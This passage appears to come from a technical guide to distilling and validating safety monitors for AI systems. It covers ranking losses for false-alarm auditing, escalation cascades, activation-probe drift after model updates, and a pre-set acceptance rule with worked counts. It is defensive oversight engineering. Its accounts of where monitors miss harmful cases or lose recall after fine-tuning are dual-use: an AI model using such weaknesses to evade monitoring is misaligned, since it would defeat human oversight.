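A loss can also teach a student the order of cases without making it copy a score scale. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, use such a loss to sort the alarms that existing monitors raise about AI agents. In their four main settings, 39% to 58% of the alarms were false. They wanted likely false alarms at the front of a queue, so a high score in their system means "probably safe", the reverse of a monitor's score.

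They had 40 verified safe transcripts per setting and no labels for the alarms. Models trained on this data from different random starts ordered the alarms differently. The researchers therefore trained three reference models, converted each one's scores to ranks between 0 and 1, and took the median rank r for each alarm. They also gave each alarm a weight q between 0 and 1, which is higher for alarms near the front of the median order. The student, with score s, then minimises

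L(rank) = Σ w_ij log(1 + exp(μ − s_i + s_j)) / Σ w_ij

w_ij = q_i (1 − q_j) |r_i − r_j|

The sums run over all ordered pairs of different alarms, and μ is a margin, set at 0.6. The loss is small when alarm i's score exceeds alarm j's by more than μ.

Suppose alarm i has q = 0.8 and r = 0.9, and alarm j has q = 0.1 and r = 0.3. The weight for putting i first is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.432, and the weight for putting j first is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.012. The order that follows the references therefore gets 36 times as much weight as the reverse order. If the two alarms had nearly equal ranks, both weights would be close to zero. A further factor reduces the whole term when two of the reference models put different alarms at the front.

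On 510 alarms, of which 239 were false, adding this ranking loss raised the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.604 to 0.619 and AUROC from 0.599 to 0.613. The full system, which also adjusts the training data and the final queue, reached 0.644 and 0.617. It found about 23 false alarms among the first 27 in its queues, compared with 17 for the best rival method and 12 for the monitors' own scores. On a larger set of 4,054 alarms, it found 94 false alarms in the first 5%, compared with 66 for the same rival. Raising the number of verified safe transcripts from 10 to 80 increased the precision–recall area from 0.593 to 0.665, a bigger gain than from the ranking loss.

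This is evidence for a ranking loss, but not for compression, because the student is the same size as its references. The student also receives only alarms, so it can't recover a harmful case that the original monitor missed, and an AUROC near 0.62 is weak. To compress a monitor this way, an engineer would replace the median with the teacher's ranks and give high q to the cases the teacher scores as most suspicious. The student would also copy the teacher's mistakes, so the training should include true labels.

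### Keep the teacher for uncertain cases

If retraining doesn't restore enough of the ranking, the company can send cases near the student's threshold to the teacher. When Kramár and colleagues widened the band of scores that their cascade passed on, errors fell at first, then rose. In *StepShield*, sending the judge only steps with a confidence between 0.40 and 0.80 cut costs by 74%.

Escalation works only if the student is uncertain where it is wrong. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) shows that the gain over escalating random cases splits into two terms, which measure how well the first model's confidence predicts its own errors and the later models' errors. A student that makes many confident mistakes therefore needs retraining or rejection.

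### When to test again

A student that passes can stop working when the monitored model, the traffic or the policy changes.

Probes are the most exposed to changes in the monitored model. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze probes on two open models and updated the models in 12 ways. Quantizing the model lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%, depending on the method. Across all the updates, the median harmfulness probe's AUROC fell by only 0.024, but its recall at a 1% FPR fell by 10 percentage points.

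The information usually survived in the new activations. In a follow-up test, Duan repaired all 111 probes that needed it by running the same unlabelled prompts through both models and fitting a map from the new activations to the old. Shire and Kim tried similar maps and found that the threshold still needed checking. The FPR was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases with one way of fitting the map, and in 13 of 27 with another. They also saw much smaller AUROC losses than Duan, perhaps because they read each probe at its best layer and averaged over tokens.

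Average confidence is a poor substitute for a new test. Shuffling a monitor's scores among its cases would leave the average unchanged but bring AUROC to about 0.5, which is chance. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) report something close to this in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR. They trained a toxicity classifier on embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text, and then disturbed the embeddings to imitate a model update. At a disturbance of 0.02, AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, while mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the errors had a confidence above 0.8.

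Sahoo and colleagues simulated the drift, and it may not have been small. They equate it with turning each embedding by about 1 degree, but their formula for random noise adds an error with standard deviation 0.02 to each of 896 coordinates of a vector of length 1, which turns it by about 31 degrees. They also report a collapse when they add the same fixed vector to every embedding. This is hard to explain, because it shifts all of a linear classifier's scores by nearly the same amount and should leave their order almost intact. In Shire and Kim's real updates, no AUROC at the chosen layer changed by more than 0.006. Sahoo and colleagues' study therefore gives good reason to distrust mean confidence, but it is a poor guide to how much damage an ordinary update does.

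A better quick check is to rerun stored harmless cases after every update and count the alarms. Over 156 combinations of update and layer, this count caught 94% of those in which the FPR had doubled or halved, compared with 2% for a rule based on AUROC. The count also cleared 89% of the other combinations. It can't detect lost recall, so a full test also needs stored harmful cases.

When the traffic changes, the guarantee on the threshold no longer holds, so the engineer needs labelled cases from the new traffic. A new policy changes the labels, so a distilled student needs retraining, whereas a prompted judge can apply the new definition of harm as soon as someone edits its instructions.

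### An acceptance rule

The company should write down its acceptance rule before anyone sees the test results. *Held-out evidence resolves follow-up measurement decisions in biological screens* (2026) is a good example from another field. It set a threshold using 140 simulated populations with nothing to find, then tested that fixed threshold on 500 others. None crossed it, so the rate of false activations was at most 1.05% with 99.5% confidence.

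If the engineer now proposes a student as the first stage of a cascade, the teacher will check only the exchanges that the student forwards, and its classification will be final. The cascade can catch only harmful exchanges that the teacher would have caught alone, so its loss relative to the teacher alone is the share of harmful exchanges that the teacher would flag but the student doesn't forward.

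The company allows the student to pass on at most 5% of harmless traffic and lose at most 5% of harmful exchanges. It applies the same 5% limit to losses among requests about pathogens, where a miss could do the most harm. It wants 95% confidence that the student meets each limit. The engineer sets the student's threshold on separate data, then tests the student once on 10,000 ordinary harmless exchanges and 1,000 independent harmful ones, 200 of them about pathogens.

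| Count | Most allowed | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless exchanges passed on, of 10,000 | 460 | 440 | 440 |
| Harmful exchanges the teacher flags and the student drops, of 1,000 | 38 | 30 | 30 |
| The same for pathogen requests, of 200 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Decision | | Accept | Reject |

The allowed counts are below 5% of each sample to leave room for chance. A student has to meet all three limits, so the company needs no correction for running several tests. But the rule also rejects some adequate students. A student with a true overall loss of 3% would meet the second limit about 94% of the time, but one with a true loss of 4% would do so only about 41% of the time. A company that wants to accept such students needs more harmful test cases. If it expects to tighten the cascade's budget later, it should also set a limit on losses at the stricter threshold.

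If the teacher alone flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful exchanges, a cascade with either student catches 870. The company should still reject student B, because it drops 12 of the 200 pathogen requests. Lowering its threshold until it sends those 12 to the teacher would be a new proposal, which must be tested on new cases and stay within the 5% limit on harmless traffic. If no threshold meets both limits, the student no longer ranks exchanges well enough for the cascade, and the company should keep the teacher on all traffic until a retrained student passes the tests.
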